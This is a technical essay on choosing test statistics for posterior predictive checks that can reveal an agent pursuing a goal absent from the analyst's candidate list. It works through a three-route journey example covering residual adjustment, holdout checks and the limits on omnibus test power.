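# Choosing test statistics that can show an agent has a goal missing from the candidate list

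## Goal models, predictive checks and the choice of a statistic

Goal inference uses an agent's behavior to work out what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent may be a taxi driver, an animal, or a program trained to navigate mazes. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning look for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, under which the observed behavior makes sense. Researchers in goal recognition usually start from a list of possible goals and ask which one the agent is pursuing. In both fields, the analyst decides beforehand which goals are possible. If the agent has a different goal, the method still produces an answer, but a wrong one.

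To check whether a model leaves something out, statisticians simulate data from the fitted model and compare the simulations with the real data. An analyst can check a model of an agent's goals in the same way, using the agent's behavior as the data. But the analyst has to choose a statistic to compare, such as the average length of a journey or the share of journeys that pass a certain place, and the result can depend entirely on that choice.

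### Goal models

A goal alone is not enough to predict behavior. An agent that wants to arrive quickly will sometimes take a slow road, and we cannot work out how often from its goal. To get probabilities, the analyst has to add an assumption about how an agent with that goal chooses its actions. A *goal model* combines the goal with this assumption. The usual assumption is *noisily rational choice*, or Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent sometimes takes worse options but takes better ones more often.

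Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built such a model for taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and assumed that a driver's reward for a route is a weighted sum of those counts. The probability of a route is then

P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Z,

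where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the available routes, so that the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the drivers' actual trips as probable as possible. On 7,403 trips that played no part in the fitting, the model's most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the driver's own.

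The same rule works for trained AI agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, then placed them in mazes with two objects to choose from. They gave each object a score and used the difference between two scores to calculate the probability that the agent reaches one object before the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that the agents have something like stable preferences. It is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because a prediction counts as correct if the agent chooses the predicted favorite more often, even if the predicted probability is far off.

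Suppose an agent has made 200 journeys between two places. Three routes connect them, and route C passes a charging point.

| Route | Steps | Journeys observed | Journeys expected by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 120 | 120 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| C (charging point) | 12 | 60 | 40 |

The analyst has thought of only one goal, to arrive in few steps, and assumes that P(route) is proportional to exp(−k × steps). The number k is the *rationality parameter*. At k = 0 the agent picks among the three routes at random, and at a very large k it almost always takes A. The best-fitting k gives A its observed share of 60%. B and C are both two steps longer than A, so the model gives each of them half of the other 40%. Each is then a third as probable as A, so exp(−2k) = 1/3 and k is about 0.55.

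The real agent did not split its longer journeys evenly, perhaps because of the charging point. If the agent cares about steps with k = 0.90 and also attaches a reward of 1.1 to passing a charging point, noisily rational choice gives the observed shares of 60%, 10% and 30%. Charging would then be an *unlisted goal*, one that drives the agent's behavior but is missing from the *candidate set*, the goals that the analyst has listed and fitted.

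### What the posterior leaves open

Analysts commonly weigh candidate goals by Bayes' rule. They multiply each goal's prior probability by the probability that the goal model assigns to the observed behavior, then rescale the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior over goals. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), does this for a whole space of reward functions. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) uses a list of candidate goals. The method learns from demonstrations how real, imperfect agents pursue each goal, then scores new behavior against each learned policy. This greatly improves recognition when agents have systematic biases, but the method can still only select a goal from the list.

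The rescaling hides bad fits because posterior probabilities add up to one whatever the agent did. When every listed goal fits badly, the least bad one still gets most of the probability. Suppose the analyst of the 200 journeys adds a second candidate, an agent with no preference among the routes. The observed journeys are more than seven trillion times as probable under the few-steps goal, at its fitted k, as under the second candidate. The few-steps goal then gets nearly all the posterior probability, even though it predicts twice as many journeys on B as the agent made.

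More data would not help when the true model is not among the candidates. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth as measured by likelihood, and even these may be far from it. They also do not think that adding a "none of the above" entry solves the problem. One would have to state how probable the data are under that entry, and even if one could, adding it would generally change the other probabilities substantially.

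*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem in robots that learn what people want from them. For example, a person may want the robot to keep cups close to the table, but the robot's list of possible objectives may not include distance to the table. The robot therefore estimates the rationality parameter together with the objective. If the person's movements look nearly random under every listed objective, the estimate is low, and the robot can treat this as a sign that the list is incomplete.

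The journey example shows the sign, since the fit lowers k from 0.90 to 0.55. But an agent with no interest in charging and a true k of 0.55 would give the same estimate, and the analyst doesn't know beforehand which k to expect. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when the listed objectives explain the input fairly well, a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise.

Comparing models by how well they fit has the same problem. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a practical guide for researchers who fit models to choices, uses an example from Palminteri and colleagues. A simulated learner faced a task in which the good and bad options swap. A model that only repeats earlier choices fitted the learner's behavior better, on every quantitative measure, than a model that stays after a win and switches after a loss. Yet the better-fitting model ignores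 reward, and only simulating it reveals that it never produces the reversal in behavior that the task is designed to study.

### The steps of a posterior predictive check

A *posterior predictive check* is a set procedure for that kind of simulation. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) gives a general account of it, building on earlier work by Donald Rubin. For goal models, the procedure is as follows.

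1. Draw a goal from the posterior, along with values for its parameters. In the journey example there is only one goal, so the analyst just draws a value of k, usually between 0.41 and 0.69.
2. Simulate as much behavior as the analyst observed, here 200 journeys, from the goal model with those values.
3. Compute the chosen statistic on the simulated behavior.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, say 1,000.
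5. Compute the statistic on the real behavior and see where it falls among the simulated values.

Drawing a new k for each simulation accounts for the analyst's uncertainty about k, so the simulated values spread out more than they would with a single best estimate. The same simulations can be used for any number of statistics, so a second check takes almost no extra work.

The *p-value* is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. Gelman advises reading it directly as a probability. A p-value of 0.4 means that, if the model is right, a repeat of the study has a 40% chance of giving a larger value than the observed one. A p-value close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces behavior like the agent's in this respect. A value in the middle means only that the behavior is unremarkable in this respect. The p-value is not the probability that the model is true.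 Gelman and Shalizi point out that how reassuring a pass is depends on how likely the model was to pass if it were false. That likelihood is lower when the check has more *power*, which is the probability that it raises an alarm when the agent has a given unlisted goal.

Statisticians disagree about whether that reading is enough. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, an email exchange on Gelman's blog, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland objects that the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. False alarms are then typically rarer than the nominal 5%, but the check also misses wrong models that a calibrated test would catch. Gelman answers that he already knows his models are false and only wants to learn where they misfit. Greenland's objection has some force for someone looking for a missing goal, because they are trying to avoid missed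 alarms.

The statistic in step 3 can depend on the behavior alone, as mean journey length does, or also on the model's parameters θ. Statisticians write the first kind as T(y), where y is the data. Gelman and colleagues extended the method to the second kind, written D(y; θ). For each draw of the parameters, the analyst computes D for both the real and the simulated behavior, and the p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated value is larger. The term *discrepancy statistic* covers both kinds.

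The chi-squared discrepancy is a standard example of D. To calculate it, the analyst squares the difference between each route's actual count and the count the model expects, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results for all routes. The expected counts change with k, so the discrepancy does too. At k = 0.55 the real journeys score 0 for A, 10 for B and 10 for C, a total of 20, whereas journeys simulated at that k score 2 on average. A discrepancy that depends on parameters is useful for studying goals because the analyst can compare the agent's behavior with the best choices under a particular goal. For example, the analyst can calculate how much reward the agent gave up with each choice, which can't be calculated from the behavior alone.

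### Two checks on the same 200 journeys

An analyst who wants to check the few-steps goal would quite naturally begin with mean journey length, since the goal is about length. The real journeys average 10.8 steps. The simulated averages center on 10.8 too, and about 95% of them lie between 10.6 and 11.0. The p-value is about 0.5, and the model passes. (It could hardly have failed, because choosing the best k amounts to matching the mean length.)

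Suppose the analyst counts journeys on route C instead. The simulated counts center on 40 with a standard deviation of about 6.6, and only about 3 in 1,000 reach the observed 60. The model clearly fails this check, though the journeys, the goal model and the simulations are the same as before.

Published checks on models of behavior also require choosing a statistic. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports a check of its models of human and language-model players, using 2,000 posterior draws and three statistics: the overall probability of working, the rate of switching and the mean payoff. It counts a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated group averages fall within 0.05 of the observed average. These statistics are sensible, but a model could reproduce all three and still be wrong about when players work or switch.

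A failed check counts against the whole goal model, including its assumption about how the agent chooses, so it doesn't prove that a goal is missing either. Ziebart and colleagues compared their rule with one in which the agent decides at each fork, based on the best route still open. Under that rule, equally good routes can have unequal probabilities. In their illustration, one of three routes gets 50% and the others 25% each, purely because of where the roads divide. If the road to C branched off first and A and B divided later, a fork-by-fork agent that cared only about the number of steps would take C about 47 times in 200 and B about 36 times, so a count of 60 on C would be only mildly surprising.

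With three routes, an analyst can tabulate every count and notice the surplus on C without any theory. Most behavior has too many possible outcomes for this. In the mazes of Brown and Young, an agent makes up to 200 moves in four possible directions, and every training episode uses a new maze. A table of whole paths would be almost all ones and zeros, so the analyst has to decide what to count.

Gelman and colleagues insist that one can reject a model without having a better one, just as a shopper can refuse a defective product when the shop has no other. They are right, but this doesn't tell an analyst where to look for a model's defects. In one of their examples, on deaths among people with a certain insurance policy, a graph by age showed that the simulated death rates were mostly too high at the older ages. They suggest that the insurer had screened out some older people at high risk.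 Age was an obvious variable to plot, but journeys can differ in many ways, and the use of C seems an obvious statistic only to somebody who already has charging in mind. It is unclear how an analyst who had never thought of charging would come to look at C.

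## Which statistics the fitted goals already match

An analyst can work out which statistics cannot fail before running any check, even without having thought of charging as a possible goal. Fitting a goal model forces it to match the observed behavior in some respects, and a statistic that measures only those respects will pass whatever the agent wants. Mean journey length was one such statistic. For many other statistics, fitting guarantees only part of the agreement, and a fairly simple formula gives the part that can still be checked.

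### Feature matching

Write f for a route's list of features (the 22 counts in the taxi model) and θ for their weights, so that the route has probability exp(θ·f)/Z. For n journeys the log-likelihood is

log L(θ) = θ·(f₁ + … + fₙ) − n log Z(θ).

The best weights are those at which the slope of this function is zero. The slope of log Z with respect to one weight is the model's expected value of the corresponding feature, because differentiating exp(θ·f) brings down a factor of f. So for each weight

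slope = n × (observed average of the feature − average expected under the model),

and at the maximum the two averages must be equal.

Ziebart and colleagues present this as a guarantee. If the driver's true reward is some weighted sum of the listed features, a model that matches the features earns the same average reward as the driver, even if its weights are wrong. For somebody who wants to imitate drivers, that is a virtue. For somebody checking the model, it rules out 22 statistics at once, along with every weighted sum of them. (In practice the match is slightly loose, because their fitting method also holds the weights down to prevent overfitting.)

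Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the result also holds in environments where actions have chance outcomes, although the match is only approximate in a finite sample because the agent may have had good or bad luck. They also cover rewards that are not weighted sums, such as the output of a neural network, for which the fit matches the average slope of the reward with respect to each network parameter. An analyst can compute these slopes but would struggle to interpret them, so with a large network it is hard to tell by inspection which statistics the fit already matches.

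The same is true of preference scores. Suppose an analyst gives each colored shape a score, as Brown and Young did for their maze agents, and fits the scores by maximum likelihood. The fitted model then reproduces the total number of times the agent chose each shape, so it cannot fail a check on how often the agent chose red triangles overall. The model can still fail a check for cycles, in which the agent prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red.

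The fitted model matches only averages. If the routes were 10, 12 and 14 steps long, an agent that used only the shortest and longest could have the same mean length as the model but a much larger spread, so the spread would be worth checking. The routes in the three-route example have only two different lengths, so the mean also determines the spread.

### What the rationality parameter absorbs

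The rationality parameter k multiplies the number of steps in a route, so fitting k makes the model's average number of steps match the agent's. Over the 200 journeys, the agent took 160 more steps than necessary, or 0.8 per journey, and the model with k = 0.55 also predicts 0.8. If the agent had taken 0.3 or 1.1 extra steps per journey, a different k would have fitted that average, whether the extra steps came from charging, a bad map or carelessness.

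Averaged over all the journeys in the fit, the agent therefore never gives up more reward than its supposed goal can explain, so testing for this is uninformative. The test becomes useful for a subset of journeys, such as those that pass near a charging point, because the same k has to fit those journeys and all the others.

Under the fork-by-fork rule, the fit matches the excess cost summed over the decisions the agent faced. Simulated journeys may pass through different forks, so their total length may not match exactly, but it will usually be close.

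*P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) gives an example of how much misfit a noise parameter can hide. The model has measurements scattering around zero with an unknown spread, and the statistic is the distance of their average from zero. The analyst estimates the spread and simulates from that single estimate. If the measurements center on some large number, the estimated spread grows with it, so large averages no longer look unusual. With n measurements, the p-value can never fall below 2(1 − Φ(√n)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For four measurements, that minimum is about 0.046, even if all four are close to a million.

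### How much of a statistic the fit has used up

Most statistics lie between mean journey length, which the fit matches completely, and statistics unrelated to the listed features. We place a statistic on this scale using the model's *score*, the slope of a journey's log probability with respect to each parameter. For a maximum-entropy goal model, the score is the journey's listed features minus their expected values. Let R² be the share of the statistic's variance that a linear regression on the score predicts. The remaining share, 1 − R², comes from the *free part* of the statistic.

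Suppose the goal model is true, and let T be the average of the statistic over n journeys, with variance σ² per journey. We can then work out in four steps how a posterior predictive check behaves.

1. By chance, T deviates from its true mean. Part of the deviation goes along with chance deviations in the listed features and has variance R²σ²/n. The free part has variance (1 − R²)σ²/n, and the two are uncorrelated.
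2. The fit moves the parameters until the expected features equal the observed ones. This also moves the model's expected T, by exactly the part of the deviation that the features predict. The gap between the observed T and the fitted model's expected T is therefore only the free part, with variance (1 − R²)σ²/n.
3. Simulated values of T scatter more widely. They contain fresh sampling noise with variance σ²/n, plus the uncertainty about the parameters, which adds R²σ²/n. The total is (1 + R²)σ²/n.
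4. The check measures the gap from step 2 in units of the scatter from step 3. The result has standard deviation √((1 − R²)/(1 + R²)).

Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, proved this for large samples and a broad class of models. If the check's p-value were accurate, the standard deviation would be 1. The table shows how far below 1 it is, and how large a deviation in the free part must be for a two-sided 5% test to reject.

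| R² | Standard deviation of the check's result when the model is true | False alarms in a nominal 5% test | Deviation in the free part needed for an alarm, in its own standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.07% | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | practically none | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | practically none | 28 |

The check rarely raises false alarms, but it also misses more unlisted goals, as the last column shows. The fit absorbs part of an unlisted goal's effect on the statistic, so only the free part can reveal the goal. The formulas of Robins and colleagues imply that when R² exceeds 0.8, a one-sided 5% check has less than a 5% chance of catching a misfit that a properly calibrated version would catch 95% of the time.

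Their main example is close to the problem of a missing goal. A regression includes one variable, and the statistic measures the effect of an omitted variable that is correlated with it. A p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable if the two variables are uncorrelated, but if their correlation is 0.99, it is nearly seven standard deviations from what a true model would give. Robins and colleagues compare the reader of such a p-value to someone who hears that it is 30 degrees outside without knowing the scale. If charging points stood mostly on long routes, charging and steps would be correlated in this way.

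R² can be high even for statistics that seem remote from the fit. Under a normal model with unknown mean and variance, the same formulas give an R² of about 0.53 for the sample's 5th percentile, even though that statistic seems to describe the lower tail. Making the statistic depend on the parameters doesn't help either. If the analyst subtracts the number expected at each drawn k from the count on C, the real and simulated counts for that draw change by the same amount, so the p-value stays the same.

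The rule applies to large samples and fairly small misfits. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson (2018), in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order*, drop the large-sample restriction and average over the prior instead. They find that posterior predictive p-values still vary less than they should, but that the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test can reach 10% in cases they construct using discrepancies that depend on the parameters. So a test that applies an elaborate discrepancy to only a few journeys is not necessarily conservative.

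### The three routes again

In the fitted model, A has probability 0.6 and B and C have 0.2 each. The only listed feature is the number of steps, which here only distinguishes the short journey (A) from the long ones (B and C).

The share of long journeys is the listed feature itself, so R² = 1 and its free part is zero. A check on this statistic cannot fail, however large the data set.

For the count on C, the variance per journey is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The variance of "long" is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the covariance of the two is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12, so R² = 0.12²/(0.16 × 0.24) = 0.375. The simulated counts have a variance of 200 × 0.16 × 1.375 = 44 and a standard deviation of 6.6, so the observed surplus of 20 journeys is 3.0 standard deviations.

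Subtracting half the number of long journeys from the count on C gives a statistic that is uncorrelated with length, so R² = 0. The half is the regression slope, 0.12/0.24. Each journey on C scores +½, each on B scores −½ and each on A scores 0. The statistic's variance is 200 × 0.1 = 20, so its standard deviation is 4.5. The observed value is 60 − 40 = 20, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the expected value of zero.

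The surplus is 20 in both cases. The adjusted statistic gives a higher result only because it removes the part of the simulated scatter that comes from variation in the number of long journeys, which the fit has already accounted for. The rule gives the same increase from 3.0 to 4.5. At R² = 0.375, results from a true model have a standard deviation of 0.67, and 3.0/0.67 is 4.5.

### Keeping the residual

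The adjustment works for any statistic that the analyst can average over journeys, and it needs no algebra.

1. Simulate many journeys, say 10,000, from the best-fitting goal model, in the same surroundings that the agent faced.
2. For each simulated journey, record the candidate statistic and all the listed features. If there are several mazes or road networks, subtract from each number its simulated average in that environment.
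3. Regress the statistic on the features. The R² of this regression is the share that the fit has used up.
4. If R² is close to 1, discard the statistic. Otherwise keep the residual, which is the statistic minus the combination of features that predicts it.
5. Run the posterior predictive check on the residual, using the same regression coefficients for the real and the simulated journeys.

For a model that isn't of the maximum-entropy form, the slopes of the log probability replace the features. The recipe takes little extra computation because it reuses simulations that the check needs anyway. It also lets the analyst spot a poor choice of statistics early. If every statistic on the list has an R² above 0.9, the planned check mostly tests whether the fitting software worked.

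Robins and colleagues proposed two versions of this correction. One subtracts from T its expected value under the fitted model, which requires refitting the model to every simulated data set. The other subtracts the part of T predicted by the score and avoids the refitting. They also proved that starting from the score for a particular alternative makes the residual the most powerful test statistic against small departures toward that alternative. The count on C is the score for a charging reward, so C minus half of the long journeys is the best statistic for detecting a weak preference for charging.

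The correction is linear and can miss other kinds of dependence. *Enhancing the performance of a posterior predictive check* (Berkhof, van Mechelen and Gelman, 2004) shows that it leaves squared deviations, which make up the chi-squared discrepancy, unchanged, and that a check based on them can still become powerless. The paper's remedy is to average the difference between the real and simulated discrepancies over the parameters, given both data sets. In data on infant temperament, this lowered the p-value of a model with a single class of infants from 0.034 to 0.012.

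### Double use of the data

Bayarri and Berger trace the weakness to an apparent "double use" of the data, which was also Greenland's complaint. Their main remedy, the *partial posterior predictive p-value*, takes the information in the statistic out of the fit. The analyst replaces the posterior with

partial posterior ∝ prior × P(data | θ) / P(T | θ),

and then simulates as before.

With the count on C as T, this means estimating k from the other 140 journeys. They split 120 to 20 between A and B, so exp(−2k) = 1/6 and k is about 0.90, the agent's true value. At that k the model predicts 25 journeys on C, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 including the uncertainty about k. The observed 60 is more than five standard deviations above that. According to Robins and colleagues, the partial posterior and the residual have the same power for small misfits. Here the partial posterior gives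 a somewhat larger deviation because charging no longer distorts the estimate of k.

The method has practical drawbacks. Berkhof and colleagues suggest carrying it out by reweighting ordinary posterior draws, giving each draw a weight of 1/P(T | θ), but they warn that this can fail when the model is wrong. It fails for the journeys because nearly all the ordinary draws of k lie between 0.41 and 0.69, while the reweighted draws should be near 0.90. The analyst would have to refit the model for each statistic instead. If T is the mean length, removing it from the fit also leaves no information about k in the data, so the simulations depend entirely on the prior.

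Another remedy is to keep the check and correct its p-value. The analyst simulates whole data sets, computes the posterior predictive p-value for each, and ranks the real p-value among them. Robins and colleagues draw these data sets from the fitted model. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, draw them from the prior. Recalibration from the fitted model works when R² is well below 1. It turns the 3.0 for the count on C into 4.5, as the residual does.

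Recalibration doesn't help when R² is 1. It only stretches the scale on which the analyst reads a result, so a result that is the same for right and wrong models stays uninformative. Moran, Blei and Ranganath demonstrate this in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* with a normal model whose mean is unknown, using the sample mean as the statistic. They apply the check to normal data and to data from a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that averaging more observations doesn't make the average any steadier. The ordinary p-value is close to 0.5 for both. The recalibrated p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both, which looks like good calibration, but the spread is just stretched noise from running a finite number of simulations.

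Gelman doesn't think the uneven distribution of these p-values needs correcting, and calls it "a feature not a bug" in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (2013), however, he argues that the low power is desirable in one example and inappropriate in the other. His view is reasonable for prediction. If the analyst only wants to forecast mean journey length, it doesn't matter that the few-steps model gets it right partly because it was fitted to the data. But a model of steps alone would have got it right with or without charging, so the pass is no evidence about a missing goal.

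### Holding out journeys

A *holdout predictive check* avoids using data twice by splitting them. The analyst fits the model to one part, simulates from that fit, and compares the simulations with the other part. Moran and colleagues prove that for the class of statistics Robins and colleagues studied, the resulting p-values are calibrated in large samples, whatever R² is.

In the Cauchy example, the holdout check rejects the normal model with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Moran and colleagues note that the check detects the misfit through the variance of the mean. The averages of the two halves differ by far more than a normal model allows, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other, even though the Cauchy data have no tendency to lie above or below the model's predictions.

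In their other main experiment, on overfitting, they simulated 50 observations from a regression with 100 coefficients and fitted it by ridge regression, in which a prior pulls the coefficients toward zero. As they weakened the prior, the estimates became very inaccurate, but the p-value from the ordinary check, which used the standardized average squared residual, stayed near 0.5. Both kinds of recalibrated p-value also failed to reject the model. The holdout check passed the model when the prior was strong and rejected it when the prior was weak. An analyst who lists more features than can be estimated from the journeys runs the same risk, which is reason enough to hold out data.

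Testing on a random split of the data can fail to reveal a missing goal. Suppose the analyst splits the 200 journeys at random and uses the share of long journeys as the statistic. About 40% of the journeys in the fitting half are long, so the model learns to predict 40%, and the share in the other half is also about 40%. Charging affected both halves equally, so the fitted k already accounts for its effect on this share. The p-values are calibrated, and they would be just as unremarkable with 200,000 journeys. In general, a maximum-entropy model fitted to plenty of data predicts the right average for every listed feature in further data of the same kind, even if its goals are wrong.

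Splitting also reduces power where a free part exists. With 100 journeys in each half, the surplus on C averages 10, which is 2.1 times its standard deviation of 4.7. That is barely enough for an alarm, and the result would depend on the split. Moran and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that the method excludes statistics that need all the observations together. They think it's often hard to tell how strongly a statistic depends on the parameters, and with the holdout check the analyst doesn't need to know. For a simulated agent, the analyst can find out in a few minutes with the regression in the residual recipe, so the holdout check isn't worth giving up half of the journeys.

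### Uniform parametrization checks

A newer alternative, the *uniform parametrization check*, tests the random numbers that could have produced the data instead of the data themselves. Any model that can simulate data does so by converting random numbers between 0 and 1 into outcomes. For example, the few-steps model at k = 0.55 could produce A for a number below 0.6, B for one between 0.6 and 0.8, and C for one above 0.8. The analyst draws k from the posterior and then, for each real journey, draws a random number from the range that would have produced that journey. If the model and its prior are right, these numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any amount of data, so any test of evenness is a test of the model with the right rate of false alarms.

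For the journeys, about 60 of the 200 numbers lie above 0.8, where 40 should. This deviation is about 3.5 standard deviations at the fitted k, and somewhat more or less for other draws. The approach has default tests that suit any model, which is attractive to somebody who has no idea what might be missing. But a test of evenness is also a choice of statistic, and here its result depends on the arbitrary order in which the routes are arranged between 0 and 1. The approach also can't create a free part. In a test of the share of long journeys, the random draw of k adds just enough noise to make the result calibrated, and the test measures only that noise.

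The results for the 200 journeys, in standard deviations, are as follows.

| Method | Count on C | Share of long journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive check | 3.0 | 0 |
| Recalibrated p-value | 4.5 | simulation noise only |
| Residual | 4.5 | nothing left to test |
| Partial posterior | 5.4 | depends on the prior |
| Holdout check, half the journeys | 2.1 on average | 0 on average |
| Uniform parametrization check | about 3.5 | 0 on average |

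### New environments

Mean journey length, which could not fail before, can fail if the agent's surroundings change. If somebody switches off the charging point on C and the agent knows it, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer C. The few-steps model, fitted to the old journeys, still predicts 40% long journeys, or 80 in the next 200. At its true k of 0.90, the agent takes B and C an eighth of the time each, which makes 50 long journeys. The prediction has a standard deviation of 9.8, so the shortfall of 30 is about 3.1 standard deviations.

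The fitted k makes up for charging in one setting, but may not in another. Similarly, Gleave and Toyer point out that several reward functions may explain the same demonstrations yet lead to different behavior, perhaps only in states that never occurred in the demonstrations. No statistic computed from the old journeys could separate such candidates.

A shortfall of long journeys doesn't prove that charging was the reason, because an agent that had become more careful would also take fewer of them. The residual can help separate the two explanations, because a change in k cannot alter how the long journeys divide between B and C. If the agent used C for charging, the surplus of 20 should disappear when the charging point is switched off. If the surplus remains, the agent has some other reason to prefer C.

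## What power against an unlisted goal can mean

An analyst who doesn't already suspect charging has no reason to compute the residual of the count on C. They might prefer an *omnibus test*, which is sensitive to any kind of misfit, to a *directed test*, which is built for one kind. A good omnibus test detects almost any fixed departure from the model given enough data, but with limited data it has much less power than the right directed test.

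### The cost of looking everywhere

Suppose the agent makes only 105 journeys, with the same preference for charging as before. The residual of the count on C then averages 3.24 standard deviations above zero, and a two-sided 5% test of it raises an alarm about 90% of the time.

Suppose the analyst watches a larger road network and takes ten measurements. Under the fitted model they are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Charging shifts one of them by the same 3.24 standard deviations, but the analyst doesn't know which. A common omnibus statistic is the sum of the squared measurements. If the fitted model is right, this sum has a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Charging raises its average by 3.24², or 10.5, which statisticians call the *noncentrality*. The other nine measurements add only noise, so the power falls to 57%, and with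 100 measurements it falls to 18%.

The noncentrality grows in proportion to the number of journeys, so with ten measurements the analyst needs about twice as many journeys to get back to 90% power, and with 100 measurements nearly five times as many.

Algeri and Khmaladze (2024), in *On the statistical analysis of grouped data*, divide an X-ray spectrum from the Chandra telescope into 750 bins, with about seven counts in each. Earlier work had found strong evidence that the background is not uniform and had recommended modelling it as a sloping line, but many classical omnibus statistics fail to detect the departure from uniformity. Some statistics, such as chi-squared, apply one formula to every bin and add up the results. When there are many bins with few counts in each, no single statistic of this type can detect every small departure from the model. Combining many of them can help, and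 weighted sums of the bin counts do better than any of them, but the analyst has to choose the weights.

Route counts are often just as sparse, since a network with only 15 two-way forks in a row has about 33,000 routes.

### Janssen's theorem

No omnibus test can avoid this problem entirely. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that every test has good power against only a limited range of small departures.

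Applying the theorem to goals requires defining their direction and size. A weak unlisted goal makes some routes slightly more probable and others slightly less, and the pattern of these changes is the goal's *direction*. Its *size* is the number of standard deviations by which it shifts the statistic that best detects it. Charging, for example, has a size of 3.24 in 105 journeys. Two goals have orthogonal directions if the statistics that best detect them are uncorrelated under the model.

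For any test with false-alarm rate α, any maximum goal size K and any small tolerance ε, there is a finite number of directions such that the test's power is within ε of α against every goal that is orthogonal to all of them and no larger than K. The test raises an alarm for such a goal hardly more often than it would if no goal were missing. The analyst fixes these directions by choosing the test, before seeing any data.

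The theorem has three conditions:

- The model under test has no unknown parameters.
- The data behave like a signal with Gaussian noise added, which is approximately true of averages over many journeys.
- The departures have a bounded size.

More data still help because of the last condition. A given goal's size grows with the square root of the number of journeys, so it eventually exceeds any K. But at every sample size, some weaker goals are still small. Janssen also proved a version for any number of observations, in which the departures shrink as the sample grows.

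The proof uses a limit on a test's total power. Take a set of orthogonal directions. For each one, find the largest difference between the test's power and α at any size up to K, and square it. The sum of these squares is at most

α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

With α = 5% and K = 1, the limit is 0.082. A test that treats 100 directions equally therefore has at most 7.9% power against a goal of size 1, whereas a one-sided directed test has 26%. For goals of size 2, the figures are 21% and 64%. The limit rises so quickly with K that it is too high to be useful for 100 directions at size 3.24. The 18% above is therefore specific to the sum of squares, and other tests can have more power in some cases.

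Goal models usually have a fitted rationality parameter, so the first condition fails. *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests* (Escanciano, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion for models with fitted parameters. Omnibus tests of these models have substantial power against small departures only in a finite-dimensional space, which the researcher usually doesn't know. Fitting also removes the directions that the model has already matched, as the R² rule implies.

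Janssen advises statisticians to find out in which directions their standard tests have the most power. People often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, as an omnibus test, but it is mainly sensitive to shifts in the median. Applied to journey lengths, it would mostly test whether typical journeys are too long or too short, which is close to what fitting k has already matched.

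The three-route example is too simple for this to matter. The shares of A, B and C can vary in only two independent ways, and fitting k uses up one of them. That leaves only the split between B and C, so a single directed test covers everything the route counts could show.

The order of the journeys could reveal more. The few-steps model treats journeys as independent, but they would depend on one another if the agent took C whenever its battery was low. The analyst can test for that pattern, but *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives*, a 2012 chapter, points out that no test can check independence against every form of dependence.

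### The test with the highest average power

A best test exists if the analyst can say which goals are worth detecting and how much each one matters. It comes from the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, which covers the choice between two fully specified models. The most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate rejects the first model when the data are sufficiently more probable under the second.

With many possible unlisted goals, there is usually no test that is best against all of them. But the analyst can give each goal g a weight π(g), with the weights adding up to one, and ask for the highest average power under those weights. The average power against the separate goals equals the power against a single mixed model, which first draws a goal according to the weights and then produces behavior from it. The lemma applies to this mixture, so the best statistic is

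B(y) = [sum over g of π(g) × P(y | g)] / P(y | fitted model).

Fowlie (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*, points out that this ratio is a Bayes factor, which Bayesians use to compare models. An analyst who doesn't think of goals as having probabilities can still use it by treating π as a statement of where they want power. *Confidence intervals with maximal average power* (2019) uses the same argument to construct confidence intervals.

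In the original data, 80 of the 200 journeys are long, and 60 of those use C. Under the few-steps model, a long journey uses C with probability ½, whatever the value of k. A charging reward of 1.1 raises that probability to ¾. The split of 60 to 20 is therefore about 35,000 times (1.5⁶⁰ × 0.5²⁰) as probable under the charging goal as under the few-steps model.

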